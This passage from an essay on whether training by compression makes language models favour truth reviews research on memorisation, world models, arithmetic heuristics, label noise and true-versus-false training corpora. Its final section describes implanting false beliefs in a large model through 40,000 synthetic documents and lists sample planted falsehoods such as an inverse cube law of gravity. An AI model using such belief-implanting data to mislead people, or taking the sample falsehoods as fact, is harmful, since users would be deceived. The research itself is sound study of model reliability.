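| Rare truth that stands alone | 100 | 20 | 10 | 2 |

With unlimited room, every item is worth storing, since each saves more bits than it takes up. But if room is limited and the rest of the corpus contains patterns that save ten bits for every bit stored, the best model keeps the first three items and leaves out the last. The two rare truths come up equally often, but the model keeps the one that follows from the theory because the theory already supplies most of its content. Marty and colleagues similarly argue that a pretrained network can reach a complex solution with less data, because it has already learned a good deal of structure and needs fewer extra bits for the solution.

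A correction to a myth can belong in either of the last two rows. It takes few extra bits if a theory of physics or medicine implies it. A bare denial is also short, because it reuses the content of the myth. But many corrections replace the myth with an unrelated fact, such as the real origin of a phrase whose popular origin story is false. If only 20 documents give the real origin, a model may learn the myth but not the correction.

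The third row also holds only if the network can get from the theory to its consequence, and small networks often can't. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, trained networks with up to half a billion parameters on a table of real companies. A network that has learned the longitudes of two companies could get the difference between them by subtraction, yet the networks stored these differences no better than differences between companies whose longitudes they had not learned. A fact and its reverse, such as who represents a company and which company that person represents, also took up as much room as two unrelated facts. The networks did save room on closely related details of the same company, such as its type and the code for that type.

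*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about questions such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" A transformer apparently needed to store each fact twice to answer at once, but storing each fact once seemed to be enough when it could write out the intermediate step. So a rare consequence of a common theory may take little capacity to encode in a model that writes out its reasoning, but a lot in one that must answer immediately.

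The theory itself also has to appear often enough in the training text. In another experiment, Gu and colleagues replaced the biographies with worked examples of calculating the slope of a line through two points. The rule is short and has many applications, but the models again learned almost nothing unless they were large enough or the examples made up a large enough share of the text.

Isolated truths have a further disadvantage because a common training technique can make a network forget them. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) analysed data in which most labels follow a rule and the rest are random. The random labels represent facts that must be memorised, like the irregular past tense "went". They show that a network with enough spare capacity can learn the rule and memorise the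 exceptions. Developers often add a penalty on large parameters, which can help the network learn the rule better but make it forget exceptions. In their tests on photographs, using features from deeper networks greatly reduced this trade-off.

Farné and colleagues point out that these facts are indistinguishable from mislabelled examples in the training data. The same problem arises when one document in a corpus gives a king's correct birth year and another gives a wrong year for a different king. Each year appears once, and nothing else in the text bears on it. A model that ignores one-off statements as noise will lose the true year along with the false one.

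## Whether training finds the short description

Even when a true theory would save more bits than it takes to encode and a network has room for it, training still has to find it. The network must also apply the theory in the time it has. Kolmogorov complexity sets no limit on how long a program may run, but a language model predicts each token in a single forward pass, one trip through a fixed number of layers. A network with 7 billion parameters does roughly 14 billion multiplications and additions in that pass.

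Suppose a sentence begins "The cup slid off the table and". In principle, a short program could predict the rest by simulating the scene atom by atom, since the basic laws of physics fit on a page or two. But a ceramic cup contains about 10²⁵ atoms, and an atomic simulation advances about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) at a time. Simulating the cup's 0.4-second fall would therefore take about 4 × 10³⁹ single-atom updates. The program would also need each atom's starting position, which isn't in the sentence.

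A network can instead use rules such as "dropped things fall", "china breaks on hard floors" and "writers like the word *shattered*". Rules for cups, eggs, phones and carpets take far more bits than the laws of physics, but each is quick to apply. A list of rules can also include errors as easily as facts. For example, it can include the popular belief that a heavier cup falls faster, which no simulation would produce.

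### What a limited observer can learn

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* builds a theory of information around this limit. It defines epiplexity as the structure that an observer with a given amount of computing time can learn from the data, measured by the information in the model that gives the shortest description of the data within that time. Time-bounded entropy is the part that still looks random to that observer.

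The shortest encoding a network can find for a file may be far longer than the file's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A pseudorandom generator, for example, stretches a short secret key into a long string that looks random. A few thousand bits of code and key can produce a gigabyte of output. If the standard conjectures of cryptography hold, no practical program without the key can predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing. Any practical network without the key therefore needs almost the full 8 billion bits to encode the file.

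Ordinary data fall somewhere in between, as in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. These two rules generate moving objects such as the glider, a five-cell shape that moves diagonally across the grid. An observer with unlimited time can apply the rules as often as necessary. An observer with little time does better by learning what kinds of objects appear and how they behave, so its best model can contain more information than the program that produced the data.

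The time limit also weakens the theorem of Kolmogorov and Levin, which assumes unlimited computation. Under that theorem, it hardly matters whether a description begins with a truth or with the matching error. With limited computation, the direction can matter a lot. For example, an ordinary computer can multiply two large primes quickly, but nobody knows a fast way for it to recover them from the product. The paper also notes that language models learn English better from left to right than in reverse. So for a real network, deriving the error from the truth may be much easier or much harder than deriving the truth from the error.

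### The board inside Othello-GPT

Researchers can check whether a network has found the process behind its data only if they know that process. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues used Othello, a board game in which players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. They trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves. It received only the name of the square for each move, not the board or the rules.

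The team then trained 64 probes, one per square, to read from the network's internal activity whether the square was black, white or empty. Probes with a hidden layer did this accurately, while linear probes did poorly. When the researchers altered the activity to represent a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the new position.

The linear probes failed because the researchers had trained them to classify discs as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, reports that the network instead represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, so a black disc is "mine" on odd moves and "yours" on even ones. Linear probes trained on those labels worked, and *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that they work even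 on a network with one layer. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks the information being probed for.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes earlier research as describing a network that first updates its internal board and then works out the legal moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeats the test on seven kinds of model, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and reports more direct evidence for an internal board. These results are encouraging for the compression argument. Like the chess networks that predicted strong and weak players from one position, Othello-GPT recovered a hidden state because the state helped it predict.

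### Good directions from a bad map

Legal moves and successful probes can still overstate how much a network has recovered. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a simplified Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that ignores the game and gives every column a probability of 1/7 still names a legal move in over 99% of positions. If the players choose columns at random, keeping track of the discs would also save almost no bits in encoding the moves until a column filled up.

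Their main experiment used taxi journeys in Manhattan. They turned each journey into a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "east, north", on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the next direction. The three sets of routes were shortest paths, shortest paths under simulated traffic, and random walks.

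The researchers then tested whether the models treated different routes to the same place as equivalent. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the same onward routes should be possible after both. For each pair, the team sampled 30 continuations that the model accepted after one route and checked whether it accepted them after the other. A single mismatch gave the pair a score of zero. In a separate test, they occasionally forced the model to take an unexpected but legal turn.

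| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds the intersection | Same place treated alike | Valid routes with 1% random detours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 91% | 10% | 69% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | about 100% | 92% | 5% | 52% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% |

The model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest route 97% of the time when there were no detours, but forcing a detour at 1% of turns made almost a third of its journeys fail. When Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's directions, they had to include streets that pointed in impossible directions and crossed over other streets.

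The test is strict, since one bad continuation in 30 counts as complete failure. The random-walk model scored 100% when the researchers compared only the next turn, and 50% when they compared longer continuations. But occasional mistakes don't explain the strange map. When the researchers added random mistakes to correct routes at the model's own error rate, they recovered a map much closer to the real one. The model with the lowest score in the table had 1.5 billion parameters, so size alone didn't solve the problem either.

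Training data mattered a great deal. The same measure gave 0.98 out of 1 for an Othello network trained on synthetic games and 0.00 for one trained on championship games, although both did well on the older tests. With random detours on 10% of moves, the network trained on synthetic games completed 97% of its games legally, and the one trained on championship games only 5%. Experts avoid most legal moves, so their games rarely include what would follow from an odd one. Shortest paths similarly leave out most possible turns.

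A false street in the network's map is harmless as long as no route in the data depends on it, just as a misconception adds few bits if little other text contradicts it. An accurate model of the world helps prediction more when the text is varied. General corpora are much more varied than a set of taxi routes, but people may still write mostly about the same few aspects of any one subject.

The researchers also gave eight language models logic puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but it treated equivalent sets of clues alike only 21% of the time. Across the eight models, that rate ranged from 8% to 53%. The models are now several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence of how current models would do.

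### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts planets' positions would pick up Newton's law of gravitation. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. On new systems its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures fit, with 1 for a perfect match.)

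To see what the network had learned, the researchers trained it a little further on the force on a planet at a small number of points, then had it predict the force elsewhere. Its predictions for our solar system were poor. They then trained it on forces from thousands of other systems and used a program to search for a formula that summarised its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples, including one proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which makes no physical sense. When a simple predictor received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law all five times.

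The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an ellipse. Kepler had described such orbits before Newton explained them, and his description is enough to predict positions in these data. Under the break-even rule, the shortest description leaves out a force law that saves no further bits. Vafa and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass and got another nonsensical formula, but two such bodies also follow ellipses. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce excellent predictions without uncovering the deeper cause, but it is weaker evidence that training missed a shorter description of the orbits.

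Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found a clearer failure in the same network. The 2025 team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. At the start of training, the token vectors of neighbouring bins are no more alike than those of distant ones, so the network has to learn the bins' order. That order has a very short description, yet after 20 billion tokens, the best linear fit for predicting the bins' positions from their token vectors had an R² of only 0.86. A circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds of points. In smaller experiments, more data or fewer bins gave a better map of the positions, while longer token vectors hardly helped.

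Liu's team then supplied the coordinates as plain numbers and added noise to the past positions during training, so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions the network could see. With only two, the network has to use something like the rule

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The acceleration comes from gravity, so the network needs the force. When the network could see two positions, probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the dimensions of the ellipse less well. When it could see 100 positions, they recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, and the R² for the force fell to about 0.9.

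A transformer can learn either account, and its architecture affects which one it learns. The version with the long context also predicted future positions more accurately, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for prediction would therefore favour Kepler's account here, and language models normally have long contexts. Liu and colleagues used one planet and a sun of fixed mass, and they knew which quantities to look for, so it's unclear how far the result extends to ordinary text. Newton's law would explain much more in a corpus that also covers tides, rockets and falling apples.

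Vafa and colleagues gave the test to three models trained on such a corpus, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions and ten values of the force, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor, even though Newton's law must have appeared many times in the models' training data. However, the values weren't labelled as forces in the prompt, and the test covered only five solar systems. The results show at most that a model trained on text stating a law may not apply it to unlabelled numbers.

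### How language models add

Addition is a better test of the compression argument, because general language models learn it from human text and a very short program can perform it. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =".

They began by replacing the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem and measuring how the answer changed. The components that mattered accounted for 96% of Llama3-8B's performance on these prompts. Within them, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce the right answers. Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and makes the numbers in that range more probable. Others respond to patterns such as a number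 being even. The researchers matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to such a pattern, and they call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

A made-up subtraction problem shows how rough rules can give an exact answer without borrowing from the next column. If the result can be any whole number from 0 to 1,000, it takes 10 bits to encode. A rule that the result is between 150 and 180 leaves 31 candidates, or 5 bits. A rule that it is even leaves 16, or 4 bits. A rule that its last digit is 8 leaves 158, 168 and 178, or 1.6 bits, and another range rule can pick out the answer.

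To confirm that the models depend on these rules, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy, initially about 95%, fell by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. It didn't fall to zero because several rules support each answer. Errors seemed to occur when the rules together gave the right answer too little support, rather than when too few rules applied.

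The example also suggests why gradient descent might settle on such a collection. A parity rule saves a bit per answer as soon as the network learns it, regardless of what else the network has learned, while half of a borrowing procedure may save nothing until the other half is in place. Pythia's training checkpoints fit this explanation. Nikankin and colleagues examined checkpoints from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic, to step 143,000, the last. They saw the final model's rules accumulate gradually and found no sign of an earlier or competing method.

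The result is far larger than the 500-bit program for addition. Each neuron in Llama3-8B has about 12,000 parameters, so 3,200 of them have 39 million, enough to hold about 79 million bits at two bits per parameter. A plain table of all sums up to 1,000 would take about 5 million bits. The neurons presumably have other uses, so the 79 million figure overstates the space the model uses for arithmetic, but it gives no sign that training compressed addition into a small space.

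These findings may not generalise far. The models read a number such as 226 as one token, which hides the digits that column arithmetic needs, and Nikankin and colleagues warn that models which read digits separately might work differently. The researchers also chose the categories of rules, and sorting neurons one at a time could make a more orderly method look like a bag of rules. Small networks trained only on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, do learn a recognisable algorithm. The findings held for Llama3-70B and the three smaller models, but none of the four is recent.

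### An error as one more rule

If a network adds by the column method, it can reproduce the errors of a pupil who never carries by skipping one step. A network that adds using thousands of separate rules may have no carrying step to skip. To give the pupil's answer of 32 for 27 + 15, it would need rules that support 32, and more rules for the thousands of other sums the pupil gets wrong. K(errors given truth) is still small in theory, but that doesn't help a network that has learned addition without a separate carrying step. This may partly explain why the models tested on *MalruleLib* predicted pupils' answers so poorly even after the researchers had explained the misconception.

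In a patchwork of rules, the truth loses some of its advantage as the base from which errors depart, because the network doesn't keep it in a single place. A rule that links broken mirrors to bad luck can sit beside one that links dropped china to breakage, and each takes effect when the text matches its pattern. Nothing forces the network to reconcile contradictory rules unless the same text activates both and one of them makes the prediction worse. If beliefs work like arithmetic, the model gives whichever answer has the most combined support from its rules in a given context, and that can be a common error. This is an extrapolation, because Nikankin and colleagues studied only arithmetic.

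A network trained on Othello can contain both separate rules and a shared picture of the world. A 2024 analysis by jylin04 and others, which Vafa and colleagues cite, also describes Othello-GPT's calculations as a bag of heuristics, although probes can read the board from its activity. In the 2025 experiments, a network that had to reconstruct the board often produced one with some wrong squares but the right set of legal moves, so it had recovered as much of the board as its original task required.

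Those experiments also show that a partial picture can be useful. The researchers gave Othello networks a few made-up labels that depended only on the board, then checked whether the networks gave the same label to two move orders that led to the same board. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70, no better than an untrained one at 0.71. But on a more natural task, judging which colour had more discs, the trained transformer reached 96% accuracy and the untrained one 75%. The trained network had information about the board available but did not use it by default on every new task.

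A model that writes out its working is less constrained by what it can compute in a single forward pass. It can do column addition one digit at a time and write down each carry, so the pupil's mistake is again a single missing step. Writing out the steps makes it easier for the model to use programs that are short but slow to run. The network still has to predict each step, though, and it can get one wrong by following a familiar false rule.

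## Experiments that train on true and false answers

The addition and orbit experiments tested whether a network finds a short rule behind its data. The compression argument also claims that a network trained on a mix of right and wrong answers should favour the right ones if they follow the shorter rule. Researchers can test this by writing the training text themselves, so that they know which answers are wrong, how common the wrong answers are and what pattern they follow.

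### Label noise and the commonest answer

The first experiments of this kind used pictures. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, took correctly labelled images of handwritten digits and added up to 100 randomly labelled copies of each. A random label is right one time in ten, so at the highest noise level each image had the correct label about 11 times out of 101 and each wrong label about 10 times. A network trained on these labels still recognised 91% of new digits. With ten random labels for each correct one, another network reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

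The true label led each false one by 11 to 10, so a network could be right by outputting the most common label for images of a given kind, without working out which labels were wrong. Rolnick and colleagues describe the noisy labels as roughly cancelling out. With more noise, though, a network needed more correct labels to learn. To reach 90% accuracy, it needed 2,000 when random labels outnumbered correct ones ten to one, and 10,000 when the ratio was fifty to one, in a training set of 510,000.

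The researchers then concentrated the errors on particular wrong digits, with 20 noisy labels for each correct one. Accuracy hardly changed until the most common false label was about as frequent as the true one, and then it dropped. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves a matching result for evenly spread errors. With K classes and enough data, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as long as the probability of a wrong label is below (K − 1)/K. For ten digits the limit is 90%, the point where the true label stops being the most common one.

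In these experiments, models learn the true answer because it is more common than any single false answer. That is reassuring about scattered errors, but a popular misconception can be more common than the fact, and Rolnick and colleagues tested only up to the point where a false answer was as common as the true one.

### Why winning pairs proves little

Krestnikov studied this question by training transformers from scratch on text. The work is a single-author preprint, and its fourth version differs considerably from the earlier ones. The main corpora contain problems in multi-step arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appears twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors are random in some corpora and coherent in others, where the wrong solutions to each type of task follow a single false rule. One such rule is a × b = a ×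 (b − 1), which makes 10 × 5 equal 40.

An obvious test is to compare the probabilities that the network gives to a correct and a wrong solution of a new problem. Pair accuracy is the share of such comparisons in which the correct solution gets the higher probability. For networks with 86 million parameters trained on random errors, it was 87.4%, which looks like a strong preference for truth.

A network with no preference for correct answers can also score highly. If half the solutions in a corpus are correct, the other half are spread evenly over several wrong answers, and the network copies these frequencies exactly, then it gives the correct answer a higher probability than any single wrong one.

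| Possible wrong answers | Probability of the correct answer | Probability of each wrong answer | Pairs won by the correct answer | Correct share against one wrong answer | Correct share against all wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | tie | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| 8 | 50% | 6.25% | 100% | 89% | 50% |

Only the last column shows that the network is copying. Krestnikov therefore lists every wrong answer that the error generator could have produced, adds up their probabilities, and calculates the correct answer's share of the total. A network that copies frequencies scores exactly 50%.

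On this measure, the 86-million-parameter networks scored 59.0%, and 59.4% on a second, independent corpus. They scored 77.6% when the correct answer was compared with only the wrong answer in the test pair. The real excess over chance is therefore 9 points, rather than the 28 and 37 points given by the two pairwise measures.

When half the solutions are wrong, even this modest preference for the correct one slightly increases log loss. A network that gives the correct solution a probability of 50% uses one bit to encode the choice between right and wrong. At 59%, it uses 0.76 bits for correct solutions and 1.29 for wrong ones, an average of 1.02. The preference must therefore come from what is easier for the network to learn, which need not be the shorter code.

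Smaller networks showed no preference for the truth on the main corpus. Krestnikov reports how far the summed share fell below pair accuracy at each size. Subtracting those gaps from the pair accuracies gives shares of roughly 12%, 22% and 36% for networks with 3.5, 12 and 26 million parameters. The shares were low because a network that can't work out an answer spreads its probability over many plausible ones, most of them wrong, and not because these networks had learned to prefer falsehood. The summed share therefore depends on competence as well as preference, and Krestnikov lists this downward bias among the measure's limitations.

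The 86-million-parameter networks kept their preference for correct solutions when random errors outnumbered them. The next table gives averages over two networks for each ratio. These averages come from a slightly different set of test problems, so the first row doesn't show 59.0%.

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Share if the network copied frequencies | Actual correct share | Correct share on problems with answers of matched length | Pair accuracy |
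| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 57.3% | 88.7% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 40.9% | 79.4% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 31.4% | 76.3% |

Pair accuracy fell as errors became more common, but the excess over copying did not shrink. This is the preprint's best support for the compression argument apart from the 59% result. However, when wrong answers outnumbered correct ones four to one, the wrong answers together still received almost two thirds of the probability.

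When they had to write their own answers, networks trained on random errors got 80% of differentiation problems, 70% of factoring problems and 61% of equations right. They got none of the multi-step arithmetic right, even though they could often recognise the correct solution in a pair. A network that only copied the frequencies of answers in its training data would also tend to write the truth if it always chose its most probable answer, because each of the scattered errors would get little probability. So a model can give true answers wherever people's mistakes vary, even if it has no preference for truth.

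### A single false rule

Correct solutions lost their advantage when the errors were coherent, meaning that they followed a false rule. At every model size from 3.5 to 86 million parameters, correct solutions scored between 43.5% and 48.8% against the false ones. Because each problem had only one wrong answer, a model that just copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50% on this comparison, however it is measured.

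The shortfall below 50% reflects the length of the solutions rather than a preference for falsehood. The false solutions were about half a token shorter on average, and each additional token lowers a solution's probability. When the two solutions had the same length, the scores were between 46.7% and 49.3%. Splitting the text into larger tokens instead of single characters also brought the smallest networks' score close to 50%.

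Krestnikov's version of the rebuttal predicts this outcome when two rules are equally common and about equal in length. When one rule is more common, the network follows it. The next results come from 3.5-million-parameter networks trained on corpora where each problem appears only once, with either a right or a wrong solution.

| Correct solutions in the corpus | Pairs won by the false rule |
| --- | --- |
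| 50% | 52.8% |
| 40% | 72.2% |
| 30% | 85.3% |
| 20% | 90.4% |

A network that learned the proportions perfectly would choose the false answer in every pair whenever false solutions were in the majority. The tested network still chose the true answer in 28% of pairs when 40% of solutions were true. This is more likely due to imprecise learning than to a bias towards truth, because no such bias appeared when true and false solutions were equally common.

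With random errors, the network still preferred the correct answer in 60% of pairs when only a tenth of the solutions were correct. An earlier version of the preprint took results like this as evidence that truth has a structural advantage even when errors outnumber it nine to one. The current version doesn't, because frequency alone can produce a preference for the truth. If the other 90% of solutions are spread evenly over more than nine possible errors, each error is rarer than the truth, and a network that copies frequencies will prefer the truth in every pair.

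Krestnikov also altered names in Wikipedia paragraphs to see whether the results carry over to ordinary prose. After training on a mixture of true paragraphs and consistently altered ones, networks preferred the true version in 46% to 49% of pairs. In another test, on paragraphs with a single name, networks trained on unaltered text gave the true name about 70% of the probability, and those trained on the mixture gave it about 52%. This is consistent with the first result, but it's weak evidence because the test had only 25 problems of matched length.

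The test with random substitutions in Wikipedia gave no usable answer. Each problem had an average of 2,764 possible false names, and though each was very improbable, their combined probability was far higher than that of the true name. Even networks trained only on unaltered paragraphs scored at most 5.6%, when they should have scored close to 100%. The preference for truth over random errors has therefore been established only in mathematics.

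### Is code length the cause?

Random errors are harder to compress than a rule, but they differ from a rule in other ways too. In two experiments, Krestnikov tried to identify code length as the cause, but both failed.

The first replaced the single false rule for each type of task with a pool of N false rules, and picked one at random for every problem. Each rule is short, but encoding the wrong solutions now also requires recording which rule was used. As with the labels in the mixture code, this adds log₂ N bits to each wrong solution, or one bit for two rules and 3.3 for ten. If those extra bits make the network less likely to learn the wrong solutions, the correct answer should do better as N grows.

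The rise in pair accuracy fits this but does not by itself confirm it, because dividing the same probability among more wrong answers makes each of them easier to beat. In the smallest networks, pair accuracy rose from 46.6% with one false rule to 77.6% with two and 88.3% with ten. The biggest jump came between one rule and two, where a model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would go from a tie to winning every pair. The combined share of all the wrong answers did not rise.

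The second experiment used a series of errors with progressively longer descriptions. Across the two experiments, the pairwise measures rose while the summed share stayed flat or fell, so Krestnikov reports both experiments as negative controls. The first step in the series was also an exception to the result on coherent errors, because the networks favoured the correct answers even though the mistakes followed a single rule. Code length doesn't explain why they favoured the correct answers over this false rule but not over others.

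A simpler check compared how well gzip compressed the test problems from nine kinds of corpus with the networks' pair accuracy on them. The rank correlation was 0.67, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance with nine points. Even a stronger correlation wouldn't resolve much, because it would still rely on pair accuracy.

A third experiment changed whether the network could predict which false rule applied. For example, a corpus might use two false rules for addition, with a coin toss deciding which one produces each wrong answer. In a second corpus, the choice might depend on whether the first number is odd or even. The possible wrong answers are the same in both, but the network can learn to predict the rule only in the second. In Krestnikov's networks, which had 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, making the rule predictable lowered the correct share from about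 55% to about 43%.

When the errors were made predictable, the correct answer went from slightly ahead of all the wrong answers combined to clearly behind them. By that measure it lost its advantage, but it was still more probable than the single wrong answer that the selector picks.

Both can be true only if the network also gave probability to wrong answers that the selector excludes. If the correct answer got 43% of the probability and the selected one got less, at least 14% went to the other answers. A network that had fully learned the selector would give those answers no probability and score 50%. A well-learned false rule therefore can't explain the drop below 50%, and Krestnikov leaves the cause unresolved. The corpora also differed in other respects, and the networks with more than a billion parameters trained on less than half of the text in the corpora.

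An earlier version proposed a "Compression–Consistency Principle", which held that small networks favour the most compressible account of the data. Its main evidence was a pair accuracy of 83%. The fourth version lists and withdraws the claims that failed its own controls, and keeps compression only as a motivation. It leaves open whether the preference for correct answers over random errors extends to ordinary language, and its results on scale remain limited.

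### Conflicting texts in different styles

Krestnikov's experiments set right and wrong solutions against each other with no hint of who wrote them. In the invented biographies that Li and colleagues used, the conflicting versions differed in style, which hinted at their source. Each version appeared in five texts, so the two were equally common. Every fact also had exactly two candidates, which makes a comparison of pairs fair.

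The model's preference for newspaper style over the style of a novel varied between types of fact. It chose the newspaper-style version 80% of the time for dates of birth but only 55% of the time for employers. The preference was no weaker when the test sentences were written like a novel, so the model wasn't just favouring facts whose original wording resembled the test. When there was no conflict, the model also learned facts faster from newspaper-style and scientific texts.

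Several models showed this preference. Facts in newspaper style beat facts in social media style 61% of the time in Llama 2 and 77% in Pythia-6.9B. For two Chinese models tested on translated texts, the figures were 57% and 60%. Within the Pythia family, the preference grew with model size.

When length and frequency favour neither answer, a model can therefore choose between them by style. It favours the style that has agreed with most other text, whether or not that text is true.

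### Does a lie cost more when it touches more truths?

According to the compression argument, even coherent falsehoods contradict other facts, and each contradiction adds bits. Krestnikov tested this in several ways.

An earlier version of the preprint describes the simplest of these experiments, in which some of the predictions in the training text were followed by an observation. For example, the false rule predicted 40 items for 10 × 5, and the text then gave a count of 50. Adding these observations did not restore a preference for the truth. The false rule's answer is always too low by exactly the first number, so the network could learn that difference as one more rule, and encoding the contradictions then took few extra bits.

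Krestnikov then gave the false theory a different excuse for every failure, such as "5 is prime, so we add the base once more". Unrelated excuses are hard to compress. But when the networks were given problems without observations or excuses, they preferred the correct solution in only 48% of pairs. Because these problems have a single wrong answer, the objection to pair accuracy doesn't apply to this result.

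A more demanding design built the check into the problem. After solving an equation, for instance, the text substitutes the solution back in, and after a chain of arithmetic it undoes each step. A correct solution leaves a remainder of zero, while a false one leaves a number that depends on the problem. The fourth version gives these pair accuracies, beside those for coherent errors without a check:

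| Parameters | With a check | Without a check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 million | 70.9% | 47.2% |
| 12 million | 64.2% | 49.6% |
| 86 million | 60.5% | 51.4% |

This is evidence for the claim, though Krestnikov measured only pair accuracy here and there were just two networks of the largest size. The result also depended on the kind of check. According to the earlier version, the smallest networks preferred the correct solution in 96% of pairs when the check was to undo the arithmetic, but in only 35% when it was to predict a nearby point on a curve from a tangent line. That prediction is inexact even with the correct tangent, so an error from the false rule is harder to notice.

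The same small networks scored only 43% on coherent errors without a check. The contradiction made the false passage less probable where it occurred, but the networks were no less likely to apply the false rule elsewhere. For compression to lead to truthful answers, the penalty for a contradiction must also change the model's output in passages that contain no contradiction, and here it did not.

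The remainder is also less random than it looks. If a false rule solves 3x + 5 = 20 by adding the 5 to the other side instead of subtracting it, the result is x = 25/3, and substituting that back gives 30 instead of 20. The difference of 10 is twice the constant 5, and the same relation holds for every equation of this form. A network with enough capacity could learn this, as the small ones learned the regular shortfall in the counts. The larger networks' lower scores would fit that explanation, but Krestnikov declines to interpret the trend because pair accuracy overstates preference less as networks grow.

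Correct text on other subjects had a weaker effect. Krestnikov added correct tasks from other domains to a corpus with coherent errors. Pair accuracy on derivatives rose from 35% to 56% when these tasks made up a quarter of the corpus, then fell again when they made up half.

### False facts implanted in a large model

These networks were trained only on text that Krestnikov generated. A large language model has already learned a detailed picture of the world, and Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how well new falsehoods hold up when they conflict with that picture. They used 24 false facts and Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, they generated 40,000 documents that treat it as true, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and fine-tuned the model on them together with the same number of ordinary web pages.

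They then tested whether the model used the fact in related tasks, defended it when challenged, and showed internal activity similar to its activity on true statements. In the strictest version of the last test, they trained linear probes on a smaller model to separate implanted falsehoods from truths on other subjects.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Under challenge | Strict probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
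| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly held | Detected none |
| Plausible earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly held | Detected two of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly held | Detected |
| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Detected |

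Implanted beliefs that contradict basic knowledge of the world were the least firm, as the claim about connected truths predicts. They also took more text to implant. The model had largely accepted the more plausible facts after 10,000 documents, while its belief in the blatantly false ones kept growing up to 40,000. For the same amount of training, using 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000 cut belief in one blatant falsehood from 80% to 50% but did not reduce belief in the more plausible facts.

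Even the blatant errors affected answers to other questions. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, and the law affected its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked the same model to find the error in a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false, so it had both versions available and gave one or the other depending on the question.

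Stating a false fact in the prompt had a weaker effect than training. The model used the fact in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports some progress from fine-tuning a model on documents about many false facts. Each document came after its fact, which was placed inside a special tag, so that the model would learn to believe whatever the tag contained. On some tests this worked almost as well as training on each fact separately, but on others it fell short.

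The comparison between kinds of facts confounds how many other facts a fact bears on with how often the training text states it. The inverse square law bears on many other truths, but many texts also state it outright. A false law of gravity therefore conflicts with both direct statements of the law and facts related to it, while a false report about a golfer conflicts with little of either. The best predictor Slocum and colleagues found was the probability that the original model gave to the false option, which explained about 60% of the variation on most of their tests. That probability reflects both repetition and connections. A cleaner test would compare facts that the training text states equally often but that bear on different numbers of other facts.

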